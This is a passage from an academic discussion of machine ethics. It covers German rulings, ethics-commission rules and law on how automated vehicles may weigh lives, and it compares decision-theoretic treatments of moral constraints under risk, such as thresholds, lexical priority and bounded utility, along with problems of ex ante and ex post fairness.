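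The court treated uncertainty differently for a plane carrying only the attackers. The state may then shoot, because holding people responsible for what they freely choose to do respects them as persons. If the suspicion is wrong, they can easily dispel it by turning away or landing, so the remaining doubt counts against them. Passengers cannot do this. The same probability of error can therefore carry different moral weight depending on who can remove the doubt.

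### The ban on offsetting victims

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had to decide how far this reasoning applies to cars. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, car-industry managers and a bishop, with a former Constitutional Court judge, Udo Di Fabio, in the chair. They acknowledged that the court's position is controversial but thought that lawmakers should follow it. Rule 9 of their twenty rules concerns accidents that a car can no longer avoid:

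- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not trade one victim's life or health for another's, which the Commission calls offsetting.
- Engineers may be justified in programming cars, as a general policy, so that fewer people are hurt.
- Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

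The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries, since a car that keeps the number of victims low will sometimes hit one person instead of five. The Commission's argument that such programming is compatible with human dignity can be set out as follows, with step 4 left implicit in the original:

1. When engineers write the program, nobody knows whom an accident will involve.
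2. A program that minimises the number of victims can lower the risk to every road user equally.
3. If it does, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later harms.
4. A program that is in everyone's interest beforehand does not treat anybody as a mere instrument.
5. Such a program is therefore compatible with human dignity.

The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for all.

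Whether step 2 is true depends on who travels alone and who travels in groups. Suppose a city of a million people has ten accidents a year in which a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one. If the cars stay on course, 50 people die, an average risk of 50 in a million. If they swerve, 10 people die, and the average risk is 10 in a million. Everyone gains if each person is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. But if half the population always travels in groups and the other half always travels alone, swerving lowers the risk for people in groups from 100 in a million to zero and raises it for people alone from zero to 20 in a million. The average risk still falls from 50 to 10 in a million, but people who travel alone have no reason to accept the program.

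Even if everyone's risk falls equally, a critic can object that the program only hides the offsetting of one person's life against others'. The engineers do not know who the victim will be, but by the time the car swerves, its sensors have detected a particular person. The car heads for her because there are five people on the other side. Vaccines also harm some people, but not as the result of such a comparison.

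The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would have justified the law on hijacked aircraft. When parliament passed that law, nobody knew who would be on board. Permission to shoot would have lowered the risk to people on the ground and, if the passengers were going to die anyway, shortened each passenger's life by only minutes. A person interviewed by Just Auto, a car industry news site, replies that the aircraft contains real people whom we can identify, whereas engineers who program a car do not know its victims. But this compares the aircraft when the order is given with the car when it is programmed. The two cases are alike when compared at the same stage. A better reply is that a missile kills almost everyone on board, while a pedestrian may survive a car swerving toward them, but this reply relies on the probability of death, not on whether the victims are anonymous.

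The Commission does not conclude from its argument that a car may kill one person to save several. It calls every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle wrong, and rejects any duty to die for others. It compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. On this reading, the permission covers safer design in general, not the choice of a victim. However, the programming the Commission describes includes keeping deaths to a minimum, which a car cannot always do without choosing a victim.

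Its members could not fully agree on what should happen if several people are already in immediate danger. They thought it reasonable to demand the option that leads to the fewest deaths, but recommended further study.

Rule 8 adds that nobody can standardise genuine choices between one life and another. In the Commission's example, a car on a hillside detects children playing on the road and can avoid endangering them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver could decide whether to risk his own death. If a programmer decides in advance, the person in the car loses that choice, even if the programmer's decision is ethically correct. This is a serious objection to programming the sacrifice, but it does not show how to avoid a decision, because the car's software will still determine whether the car goes over the cliff.

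### What German law adopted

The Commission's rules had no legal force. In July 2021, Germany passed an act on autonomous driving, which covers vehicles that can drive without a driver in approved areas. Each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority.
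- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

The act contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the permission to reduce their number. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it plausible that the act follows a Kantian line against offsetting lives, given the court's rulings and the view of the Commission, of which Lütge was a member. They still call for a clear statement, because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle the matter themselves. They also point out that the act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who is obeying the law may take the difference into account.

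The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's decree, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), turns the act into technical duties. The vehicle must detect people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to all affected legal interests by the act's standards, and brake or swerve accordingly. It must not treat the protection of people outside the vehicle as less important than that of its occupants. Engineers therefore have to program the vehicle to weigh risks without a rule for weighing one life against five.

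This gap appears to remain. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by parliament's research service, reports that the provisions introduced in 2021 still govern driverless vehicles in approved areas, and that a new government bill would simplify the terminology for less automated ones. Parliament passed the bill in March 2026 as the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). None of parliament's amendments to the bill concerns the accident-avoidance system, and the decree, as revised in May 2026, still refers to the act's standards for weighing risks.

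### Four ways to encode dignity

A weighted number adds dignity to the other factors:

V(a) = H(a) + w × D(a),

where H(a) is the option's score for harm, D(a) its score for dignity and w the weight of dignity. Suppose w is 1, each death scores −100 for harm, and using a person as a means scores −300 for dignity. Steering into the cyclist to slow the van is then worth −400, and staying on course is worth −500, so the van uses her. With only three people at the bus stop, staying on course is worth −300, and the van spares her. Using a person is as bad as three deaths on this scale, so it has what Kant calls a price. An infinite weight would not help, because every option that violates dignity would then be worth −∞, whether it violates the dignity of one person or of a thousand.

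Under lexical priority, the machine compares options on dignity first and considers harm only to break ties. The Commission's Rule 7 has this form, ranking human life above animals and property. The Commission recognized that property damage could mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, but kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most accidents.

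A prohibition rules out a type of act before the machine compares the remaining options. The court's ruling is a prohibition of this kind, since no number of people in the stadium would make the shot permissible. The ban on personal features applies even earlier, because it removes age and gender from the factors that Baum and Slavkovik's function f_M may return, so they cannot affect the value of any option.

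A veto comes after the valuation and blocks any option whose dignity score is below a set limit, however well the option scores on other factors. Unlike a prohibition on a type of act, a veto can also block the option of doing nothing. The designers can let the person concerned lift the veto, for example when the woman has told the robot that it may come in.

The table applies the four encodings to choices with certain outcomes. The dignity scores count every violation, whoever commits it, and the veto blocks any option with a score below 0. In the last column, harm is equal.

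| Encoding | Go in to the fallen woman, or stay out | Use the cyclist, or let five die | Use one person, or let somebody else use two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted number | go in | use the cyclist | use one |
| Lexical priority for dignity | stay out | let five die | use one |
| Prohibition on using people merely as means | go in | let five die | let somebody else use two |
| Veto on any loss of dignity | neither passes | let five die | neither passes |

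Lexical priority leaves the woman on the floor for forty minutes because going in scores −2 for dignity and staying out scores −1. The veto blocks both options, so the robot needs a fallback, such as asking a human. The prohibition on using people lets the robot in, because it enters to help her, and comes closest to Kant in the other two cases. But it doesn't cover embarrassment and lost privacy, which still need a score. A designer can therefore combine the prohibition with a weighted score for lesser indignities, though the prohibition will need a further rule for violations that are only probable. This combination still lets five people die to avoid using one, and it would let five hundred die for the same reason. A designer who wants an exception for large numbers has to say how many lives justify it, which again allows dignity to be traded against other values.

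## Moral prohibitions when a violation is only probable

A prohibition is easy to apply when the outcome of each option is certain. If steering left would certainly kill a cyclist, a ban on killing innocent people rules out that option. Usually, though, a machine can only estimate how likely each outcome is. If it estimates a 3 per cent chance that the cyclist will be in the way, the ban alone does not determine whether that risk is too high.

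Philosophers call a moral prohibition a constraint if it holds even when breaking it would have better results. A constraint against killing, for example, forbids killing one person even to prevent several other killings. Absolutists believe that some constraints hold however much good is at stake. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Kant, who held that we must always keep our promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Huemer argues that all absolutist views have difficulty dealing with probabilities.

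The doubt can also be about facts other than consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is endangered by someone else and cannot tell whether the other person is attacking or is unaware of the danger. Killing an attacker may be permissible even if killing someone unaware of the danger is not. Similarly, a person who has forgotten the details of a promise may not know which acts would break it.

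### Forbidding any risk

The strictest treatment forbids every option that has any chance of breaking the constraint. The argument is that if no benefit can justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see how a benefit could justify risking that person's life.

Suppose driving a friend to the airport carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The strict rule forbids the drive, and would forbid an ambulance journey for the same reason. Huemer points out that almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so a strict rule about promises would forbid everything, including staying in bed. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, the set of permissible options would then always be empty, so the machine would always have to use its fallback.

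The opposite rule, which forbids an action only when it is certain to violate a constraint, is no better. Hardly anything is certain, so the constraint would almost never apply. The rule would permit a van to take an action with a 99.9 per cent chance of killing the cyclist if other people's convenience were judged to outweigh her life.

An absolutist might save the strict rule by applying it only to intended harm. The driver on the way to the airport does not intend to hit anybody, so the trip is allowed. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that people cannot be certain of their own intentions. This is less of a problem for a machine whose designers can inspect its planner, because they can check whether a plan would still work if the victim were absent.

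Huemer raises a better objection with the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot intends to kill the inhabitants and has every reason to think they are innocent. He argues that their innocence was not part of his plan, because killing soldiers would have frightened the enemy just as well. To condemn him, the absolutist must forbid intentionally harming people who are probably innocent. That prohibition requires a threshold for how probable their innocence must be, and the pilot's plan does not determine it.

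### Probability thresholds

The obvious compromise is to set a threshold for the probability of violation. The constraint forbids any option above the threshold, whatever its benefits, but large enough benefits can justify the risk of an option below it. Different constraints can have different thresholds.

Critics ask what could justify a threshold of 0.1 per cent rather than 0.2 or 0.01. A designer can answer that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that any reasonable number is better than none. But that would make the threshold a convention, which is an odd basis for a rule that is supposed to be absolute.

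Jackson and Smith raised a more serious problem with a case called Two Skiers. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory requires him to kill skiers who are trying to cause an avalanche, but absolutely forbids killing any who are unaware of the danger.

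Let the threshold be 0.10, and let each skier have a probability of 0.06 of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting either skier is permissible, because 0.06 is below the threshold. The probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.06)² = 0.1164,

which is above it. The marksman may therefore shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both.

If each shot is judged separately, as one reply proposes, then whether the marksman may shoot both skiers depends on the number of bullets used, which is hard to believe. Shooting them with two bullets is permissible because each shot falls within the threshold, but hitting both with one bullet is a single act with a probability of 0.1164 of killing someone innocent, so the threshold forbids it.

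Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If one act is appropriate whether or not you do a second, and the second is appropriate whether or not you do the first, then doing both is appropriate. Suppose a bomb-disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. The "whether or not" clauses rule this out as a counterexample, because cutting the blue wire is not appropriate if she also cuts the red one. The skiers case is different because neither shot affects what the other does.

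A defender of thresholds could deny that the shots are morally independent and treat the threshold as a budget. The first shot uses up 0.06, which leaves too little for the second. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below 0.01 per cent, a thousandth of the threshold. After 1,054 convictions at that level, the probability of having punished at least one innocent person passes 10 per cent, and the courts would have to stop convicting. If each juror had a separate budget instead, the standard of proof would depend on how often the jurors had served before. Robot designers would likewise have to decide whether each robot has its own budget or the whole fleet shares one.

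Patrick Hawley proposed eliminating every option above the threshold, then choosing among the rest, perhaps by expected utility. In Two Skiers, this rule eliminates shooting both and leaves the marksman to shoot one. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, replies with thirty patients who all need treatment. Each has a 90 per cent chance of responding to drug A and a 10 per cent chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A has a 96 per cent chance of harming at least one patient, so even a threshold of 95 per cent eliminates it. Giving any of them drug B raises that chance. The rule therefore eliminates every treatment, even though giving everyone drug A is plainly right.

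In a later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty is general for rules that forbid an act because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. If such a rule allows some risks and forbids others, it will treat the same acts differently depending on whether they are described singly or together. It also cannot guide a forced choice between two forbidden acts. With a threshold of 0.10, an 11 per cent chance of killing someone and a 90 per cent chance are equally forbidden, even if the machine must take one or the other. An absolutist can avoid this result only by comparing options.

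### A threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch keep the threshold but apply it to each person separately. On their view, constraints protect the rights of individuals. Each skier has a right against the marksman, but the pair has no additional right. Each skier has a 0.06 probability of being wrongfully killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The view also explains why a society may have criminal courts, even though they will almost certainly punish somebody innocent. A careful court exposes each defendant to only a small risk of wrongful punishment.

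The same problem arises when one person faces several risks. Suppose a patient needs three treatments, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of harming her. Each treatment is permitted under a threshold of 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one harms her is 11.5 per cent.

Huemer's main objection is that the rule prefers spreading risk over many people to placing slightly more of it on one. Take two ways of stopping a disaster:

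| | Exposes 100 people to a 0.09 risk each | Exposes one person to a 0.11 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to any person | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Expected number of innocent people killed | 9 | 0.11 |
| Probability of killing at least one, if the risks are independent | 99.99% | 11% |
| Verdict with a threshold of 0.10 per person | permissible | forbidden |

Huemer gives a more extreme example. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, each of whom has at most a 10 per cent chance of being killed. If an act is prohibited only when someone's risk of being wrongly killed exceeds 10 per cent, the soldier must choose the missile.

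A defender could add a limit on the total expected number of victims, which would rule out the missile. But a limit of 0.10 would also bring back the original problem, because it would permit shooting one skier (0.06 expected innocent victims) but forbid shooting both (0.12).

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, shows that the problem does not depend on where the threshold is. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes. City officials tell him that his car contains a virus that will escape if he drives, spread across the world, and almost certainly kill exactly one person, who could be anybody. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far less than the risk that ordinary driving imposes on a passenger. Any workable threshold per person allows the trip, yet he clearly may not kill someone to get a pair of shoes.

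### Lexical priority

A machine can treat a moral constraint as lexically prior to all other considerations. It gives each option two numbers. The first is −1 if the option breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the second measures all other good. Under uncertainty, the machine calculates the expected value of each number. It chooses the option with the higher first expected value and compares the second only if the first are equal.

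Under lexical priority, a machine prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone to a 99 per cent chance, whereas an infinite penalty would make the two tie. The machine also always has something to do, because it picks the option least likely to involve a violation, even when every option carries some risk. Lexical priority is perhaps the most faithful of the available treatments to the idea that no amount of lesser good can make up for a wrong.

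A choice between two rescue plans defeats lexical priority. The first plan has a 1.0001 per cent chance of killing a bystander and saves a million people, while the second has a 1 per cent chance and saves nobody. Their lists are (−0.010001, 1,000,000) and (−0.01, 0), so the machine chooses the plan that saves nobody. Any difference in the first number, however small, outweighs any number of lives saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lexical priority violates the continuity axiom.

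Lee-Stronach repairs the rule by having the decision-maker ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. In the example, an official decides whether to raise a speed limit, and public safety has lexical priority over passengers' satisfaction. Raising the limit would almost certainly make pedestrians more careful, but would be disastrous if it did not.

| | Raise the limit | Keep the limit |
|---|---|---|
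| Probability that pedestrians are careless | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| Safety value if they are careless | −1,000 | −2 |
| Safety value if they are careful | 0 | 0 |
| Expected safety value | −1 | −0.9 |
| Expected safety value after the repair | 0 | −0.9 |
| Satisfaction of passengers | 1 | −1 |

Without the repair, the official must keep the limit. The repair excludes any possibility whose odds relative to the most probable alternative are below 1 to 99. If the official raises the limit, the odds of carelessness are 1 to 999, so the repair excludes that possibility and raising the limit becomes the better option.

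On Lee-Stronach's account, the right figure can differ from 1 to 99 depending on the setting. It is whichever figure would work best as a policy, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence, the time available and the decision-maker's skill at weighing evidence. An official who considered every far-fetched possibility would make slower and worse decisions about safety.

This is a sensible answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it has an awkward result in the example. Raising the limit has the lower expected safety value, and it is preferred only because the official ignores its worst outcome. If safety comes first, ignoring that outcome needs a strong excuse. The official's excuse is a limited ability to reason about small probabilities, and Lee-Stronach concedes that a more capable agent might not have that excuse. A machine that could calculate such probabilities reliably would have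 less reason to ignore them, and would be left with the unrepaired rule.

The repair also doesn't solve the problem of small differences between larger risks. A 2 per cent chance of killing a bystander is too high to ignore, so the machine would still sacrifice a million people to avoid raising that chance to 2.0001 per cent.

Like the other rules for ignoring small probabilities that Barrington (2022) examines in *Deontological decision theory*, the repair depends on how the official divides up the possibilities. It counts carelessness if this is treated as one possibility with a probability of 0.05, but ignores it if it is divided into ten kinds with a probability of 0.005 each. Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory must first specify which possibilities matter, for example risks to particular people or the chance that anybody at all is harmed. That demand is fair, but it means that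 the official cannot apply the odds rule until someone has made a further moral decision.

### A ceiling on the value of doing good

The remaining treatment uses ordinary expected utility. It relies on consequentializing, which means restating a theory about right and wrong acts as a ranking of outcomes. For example, a prohibition on killing one person to save several becomes a ranking that places any outcome in which the agent has killed below any outcome in which the agent has only let people die. The ranking gives the same verdicts as the prohibition, even if it does not explain them.

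Probable violations are easiest to handle when constraints are not absolute. Huemer prefers such constraints, and suggests giving a violation a finite weight W and a probability p of violation the weight p × W. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 1,000 people die. Killing for certain would then have to save more than 1,000 lives, a 5 per cent risk of killing more than 50, and a 1 per cent risk more than 10. This approach gives up absolutism, since the machine would kill an innocent person to save 1,001 others. Huemer does not see what evidence supports a stricter constraint.

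Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, show how to keep absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory, and D. Black defended a similar approach in 2020. The trick is to put an upper limit on how much the lesser good can be worth in total, and to make a violation worse than that limit. Let killing an innocent person have a utility of −1,000, and let saving n lives have a utility of

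U(n) = 100(1 − 2^(−n/10)).

Saving 10 people is then worth 50, saving 20 is worth 75 and saving 30 is worth 87.5. Each additional 10 lives adds half of the remaining difference from 100, so the total never reaches 100. Therefore, no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, although saving lives can justify a small enough risk of killing someone.

| Risk of killing one innocent person | Expected loss | Smallest number of lives that justifies it |
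|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 11 |
| 9% | 90 | 34 |
| 10% | 100 | none |
| 100% | 1,000 | none |

This handles the airport and the two rescue plans well. The drive lowers expected utility by 0.0001, which a modest benefit to the friend can outweigh. The extra 0.0001 per cent risk to the bystander lowers it by only 0.001, while a million lives are worth nearly 100. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn find it untenable to treat lives as infinitely more important than minor ailments. They too examine bounded values as a way to get reasonable trade-offs with risk.

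However, the scale has a built-in threshold. The ratio of 100 to 1,000 means that no benefit is enough when the risk is above 10 per cent, and a critic can ask why the threshold is not 5 or 20. But the verdict doesn't change abruptly at that point, because the number of lives required rises steadily as the risk approaches 10 per cent.

The ceiling causes problems even when no constraint is at stake. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call views of this general kind timid and argue that they have implausible implications. On the scale above, saving 30 people for certain is worth 87.5, while an 87 per cent chance of saving a million is worth only 87, so the machine would save the 30. If losses have a matching floor at −100, the machine becomes reckless instead, and would accept an 87 per cent chance of losing a million people to avoid losing 30 for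 certain.

A machine that uses a bounded scale can also choose an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger. One plan saves ten people, chosen at random, and is worth 50 on the scale. Another has a 2 per cent chance of saving all 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody, so it is worth about 2. The machine chooses the first plan, even though each person has a 1 per cent chance of survival under it and a 2 per cent chance under the second.

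Two Skiers is a problem here too. Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting one is worth 50 − 40 = 10, but shooting both is worth only 75 − 80 = −5. A marksman with two bullets would therefore shoot one skier and let the other's avalanche kill ten people. If he had only one bullet, which would hit either both skiers or neither, he would let all twenty people die. This does not violate Huemer's principle, because on this scale the second shot is appropriate only if the marksman does not take the first. But he lets the second group die only because the first is already safe, which is the familiar drawback of an upper limit on value.

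The same feature makes it unclear when counting should start. Lee-Stronach imagines a donor who has given $1,000 to cure headaches and then gets another $1,000 to give away. If past gifts count, curing more headaches is now worth very little. If each gift starts a new count, giving in instalments is worth more than giving the same amount at once. A rescue robot faces the same problem. If it counts every life it has saved, then after the first hundred, saving ten more people is worth about 0.05 and would justify only a one-in-20,000 risk of killing someone. If the count restarts with each rescue, three rescues of ten people score 150 in total, while a single rescue of thirty scores 87.5.

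In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach tries to explain why the moral value of benefits should have an upper limit. Moral considerations are not always separable, so the value of one can depend on the presence of another. If a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, that happiness has little or no moral value as a reason for the torture. Kant made a similar point when he treated a good will as the condition of the value of everything else, including happiness. This plausibly explains why benefits count for less when a wrong produces them. But the formula also requires that saving thirty people reduce the value of saving the next ten even when nobody has wronged anyone, and the account does not explain why it should.

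Even a successful formula for constraints would leave out part of ordinary morality. *Duty And Doubt* criticises several earlier attempts to combine deontology with decision theory because they do not allow for supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires. A rule that requires the option with the highest expected utility makes a heroic act compulsory whenever it is that option.

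### Doubts about multiplying by probability

Tenenbaum thinks that deontologists should not multiply values by probabilities at all. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to maximize something, as an investor does, but following a rule against lying is not an attempt to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it does not follow that a statement with a 10 per cent chance of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as a certain lie.

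Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to kinds of act, and that risk can change which kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, endangering a person and exposing a person to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. A police officer may endanger others in a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but a driver may not do so to get an apology from someone who cut in front of him. Tenenbaum adds that he shoots so badly that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres. Only the shooting counts as endangering the man, so probability alone cannot explain the difference. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, also looks for a solution in the nature of risk, and distinguishes a conception of risk based on probability from one based on what is normal.

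The boundaries between these kinds of act are vague, which Tenenbaum considers an advantage. If a shot at an attacker would seriously endanger a bystander, aiming a millimetre further away does not make it permissible. With a numerical threshold, some change that small must turn a forbidden shot into a permitted one. But a machine that classifies acts as "endangering" must also draw the line somewhere, and a programmer who uses a probability to draw it has reintroduced a threshold.

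Tenenbaum also holds that a rule can oblige people to find out whether it applies. A host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to ask his guest what she eats. He can't just infer that she probably eats meat because she has lived in Texas all her life. Once she has told him, he knows, and further inquiries would waste time. Under a similar rule, a care robot must check a patient's allergy record before it hands over a drug.

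But the standard for knowing seems to shift with the stakes. In another example, the owner of a placid llama knows that it does not spit, and lets children stroke it for money. He then learns that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that contact with it would leave the child in agony for life. Tenenbaum suggests that the owner may no longer know that the llama will not spit, though nothing about the llama has changed. If so, the evidence a person needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, which comes close to weighing probability against harm after all.

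Tenenbaum is less worried by Two Skiers than Huemer is, because he accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible. He imagines taking his dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy. The colleague would have a reaction only if the two of them got stuck in a lift with the dog, so an occasional ride is acceptable. Riding with the dog all day as the lift operator is not acceptable, even though each ride is as safe as before. He treats the whole series of rides as a further act with its own moral character. This view fits machines well, since their designers choose a policy for thousands of occasions and can judge it as a whole. It is less helpful in Two Skiers, where the marksman needs to know how many skiers he may shoot now.

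Hansson's doubts extend beyond constraints, partly because a reckless act can, by luck, harm nobody. His own standard, an equitable social system of risk-taking, permits the drive to the airport without any threshold. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not say what makes a risk part of such a system. This omission matters most in emergencies like Two Skiers, where no established practice distributes the risks.

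The table applies the four treatments and their main variants to the same choices. The alternative to acting carries no risk of breaking the constraint, and below a threshold the machine compares the expected numbers of lives.

| Treatment | Drive to the airport | Two Skiers, 6% each | 5% risk of killing one to save 20 | 9% risk of killing one to save one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | no | shoot neither | no | no |
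| Threshold of 10% on the total risk | yes | shoot either, not both | yes | yes |
| Threshold of 10% for each person | yes | shoot both | yes | yes |
| Lexical priority | no | shoot neither | no | no |
| Lexical priority, ignoring odds below 1 to 99 | yes | shoot neither | no | no |
| Bounded utility | yes | shoot neither | yes | no |

Under bounded utility, the marksman shoots neither skier, but only because of the numbers chosen. A killing counts as −1,000, so a 6 per cent risk of killing counts as −60, which outweighs the 50 assigned to ten lives. If a killing counted as −800, the risk would count as −48 and the marksman would shoot one of the skiers.

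## Who bears the risk, and when to average

In Two Skiers, a 10 per cent threshold on the total risk forbids shooting both skiers, but the same threshold applied to each person separately allows it. The two rules use the same probabilities but combine them across people differently. How a machine combines them also matters when no option breaks a constraint.

Suppose a hospital robot has one dose of an antidote and two poisoned patients, Ann and Ben, who will both die without it. The robot can toss a coin to decide who gets the dose, give it to Ben, or split it. A whole dose always works, but half a dose works only if the batch is strong, which has a 50% chance. Splitting the dose therefore saves either both patients or neither.

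| | Toss a coin | Give it to Ben | Split it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's and Ben's risks of death | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inequality of their risks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average inequality of their outcomes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inequality in risk is the difference between Ann's risk and Ben's. For the inequality in outcomes, a death counts as 1 and survival as 0, so the inequality is 1 if exactly one patient dies and 0 otherwise.

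A judgment is ex ante if it depends on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post if it depends on what people actually get. The ex ante measure averages over the outcomes first and then compares Ann with Ben, so the coin toss comes out as equal as the split. The ex post measure compares them within each outcome and then averages. The toss is then as unequal as giving the dose to Ben, because either way one patient dies and the other lives. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, call this the "ex ante/ex post" problem, and think it has received far too little attention from people who judge policies only by their effects on well-being.

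A rule that only adds does not have this problem. The two patients' risks of death add up to 1 for every option, and the average number of deaths is also 1. As *Assessing risky social situations* points out, the sum of people's expected utilities always equals the expected value of the sum, even if their fates are linked, as they are when the robot splits the dose. Maximin lacks this property. The worse of the two patients' chances of survival is 0.5 for the toss, 0 for giving the dose to Ben and 0.5 for the split. But the chance that whoever is worst off in the outcome survives is 0, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

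Someone may care about both kinds of inequality. Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argue that a measure must then deal with inequality and uncertainty together. The simplest compromise is to average the last two rows of the table, which gives 0.5 for the toss, 1 for giving the dose to Ben and 0 for the split. *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* develops a more general measure that allows for preferences both for lotteries over unfair allocations and for "shared destiny".

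Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty aggregation values an option in each context and then averages those values. If a designer adds inequality of outcomes to the moral factors, the formula therefore gives no advantage to having the robot toss the coin. In a footnote, they refer to a taxonomy by Dietrich and Jabarian that covers both ex ante and ex post approaches.

### A small risk to dignity

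The order can matter even when only one person is affected. Suppose a care robot can send a doctor a photograph of a patient's wound, with a 1 per cent chance that the picture leaks and violates the patient's dignity. One designer scores a leak at −1,000 and a safe transmission at 10. Sending the picture is then worth

0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 10 = −0.1,

so the robot does not send it if doing nothing is worth 0. Another designer allows any option whose probability of violating dignity is below 5 per cent, and then considers only the medical benefit. This robot sends the picture.

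The limit is sometimes the stricter rule. If the chance of a leak were 6 per cent and a safe transmission were worth 100, sending would have an expected value of 34, but the limit would forbid it.

The score of −1,000 is applied within an outcome, before the averaging. The 5 per cent limit can only be applied across outcomes, because it limits a probability, and within a single outcome the picture has either leaked or not.

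### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) gives the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. It applies expected utility theory to both each person's prospects and the moral ranking of options, then adds two main premises. Impartiality means that it makes no moral difference which person is in which position. The ex ante Pareto principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly states it, requires choosing one option over another if it is better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account. A companion principle treats two options as equally good if they are equally good for each person. It follows that the moral ranking matches the expected sum of people's utilities. The theorem applies only to fixed populations, not to comparisons between populations of different sizes.

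The antidote case shows how much these premises imply:

1. Ann and Ben each have a 0.5 chance of survival whether the robot tosses a coin or splits the dose. By the Pareto principle for equal prospects, these options are equally good.
2. By impartiality, giving the dose to Ben is as good as giving it to Ann.
3. By expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good results is as good as either of them, so tossing the coin is as good as giving the dose to Ben.
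4. All three options are therefore equally good.

None of these steps adds anything up. Anyone who still thinks that one of the options is better must reject a premise.

The theorem supports traditional utilitarianism less than it appears to, because its utilities, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, need not measure well-being. Treating Ann and Ben impartially also requires putting their utilities on a common scale, which their separate rankings do not provide.

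Another limitation arises when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can accept both the ex ante and the ex post criterion when there is risk, but not when there is uncertainty. Suppose two men are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight. But the total is −4 whoever wins. If both men used the same probabilities, their chances of winning would add up to 1, and they could not both expect to gain. A machine can use its own probabilities for everybody, but "better for each person" then means better by the machine's estimates, which those people may reject.

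### Diamond's objection

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) objects to step 3. On this objection, tossing a coin is better than giving the dose to Ben because it gives Ann a chance too.

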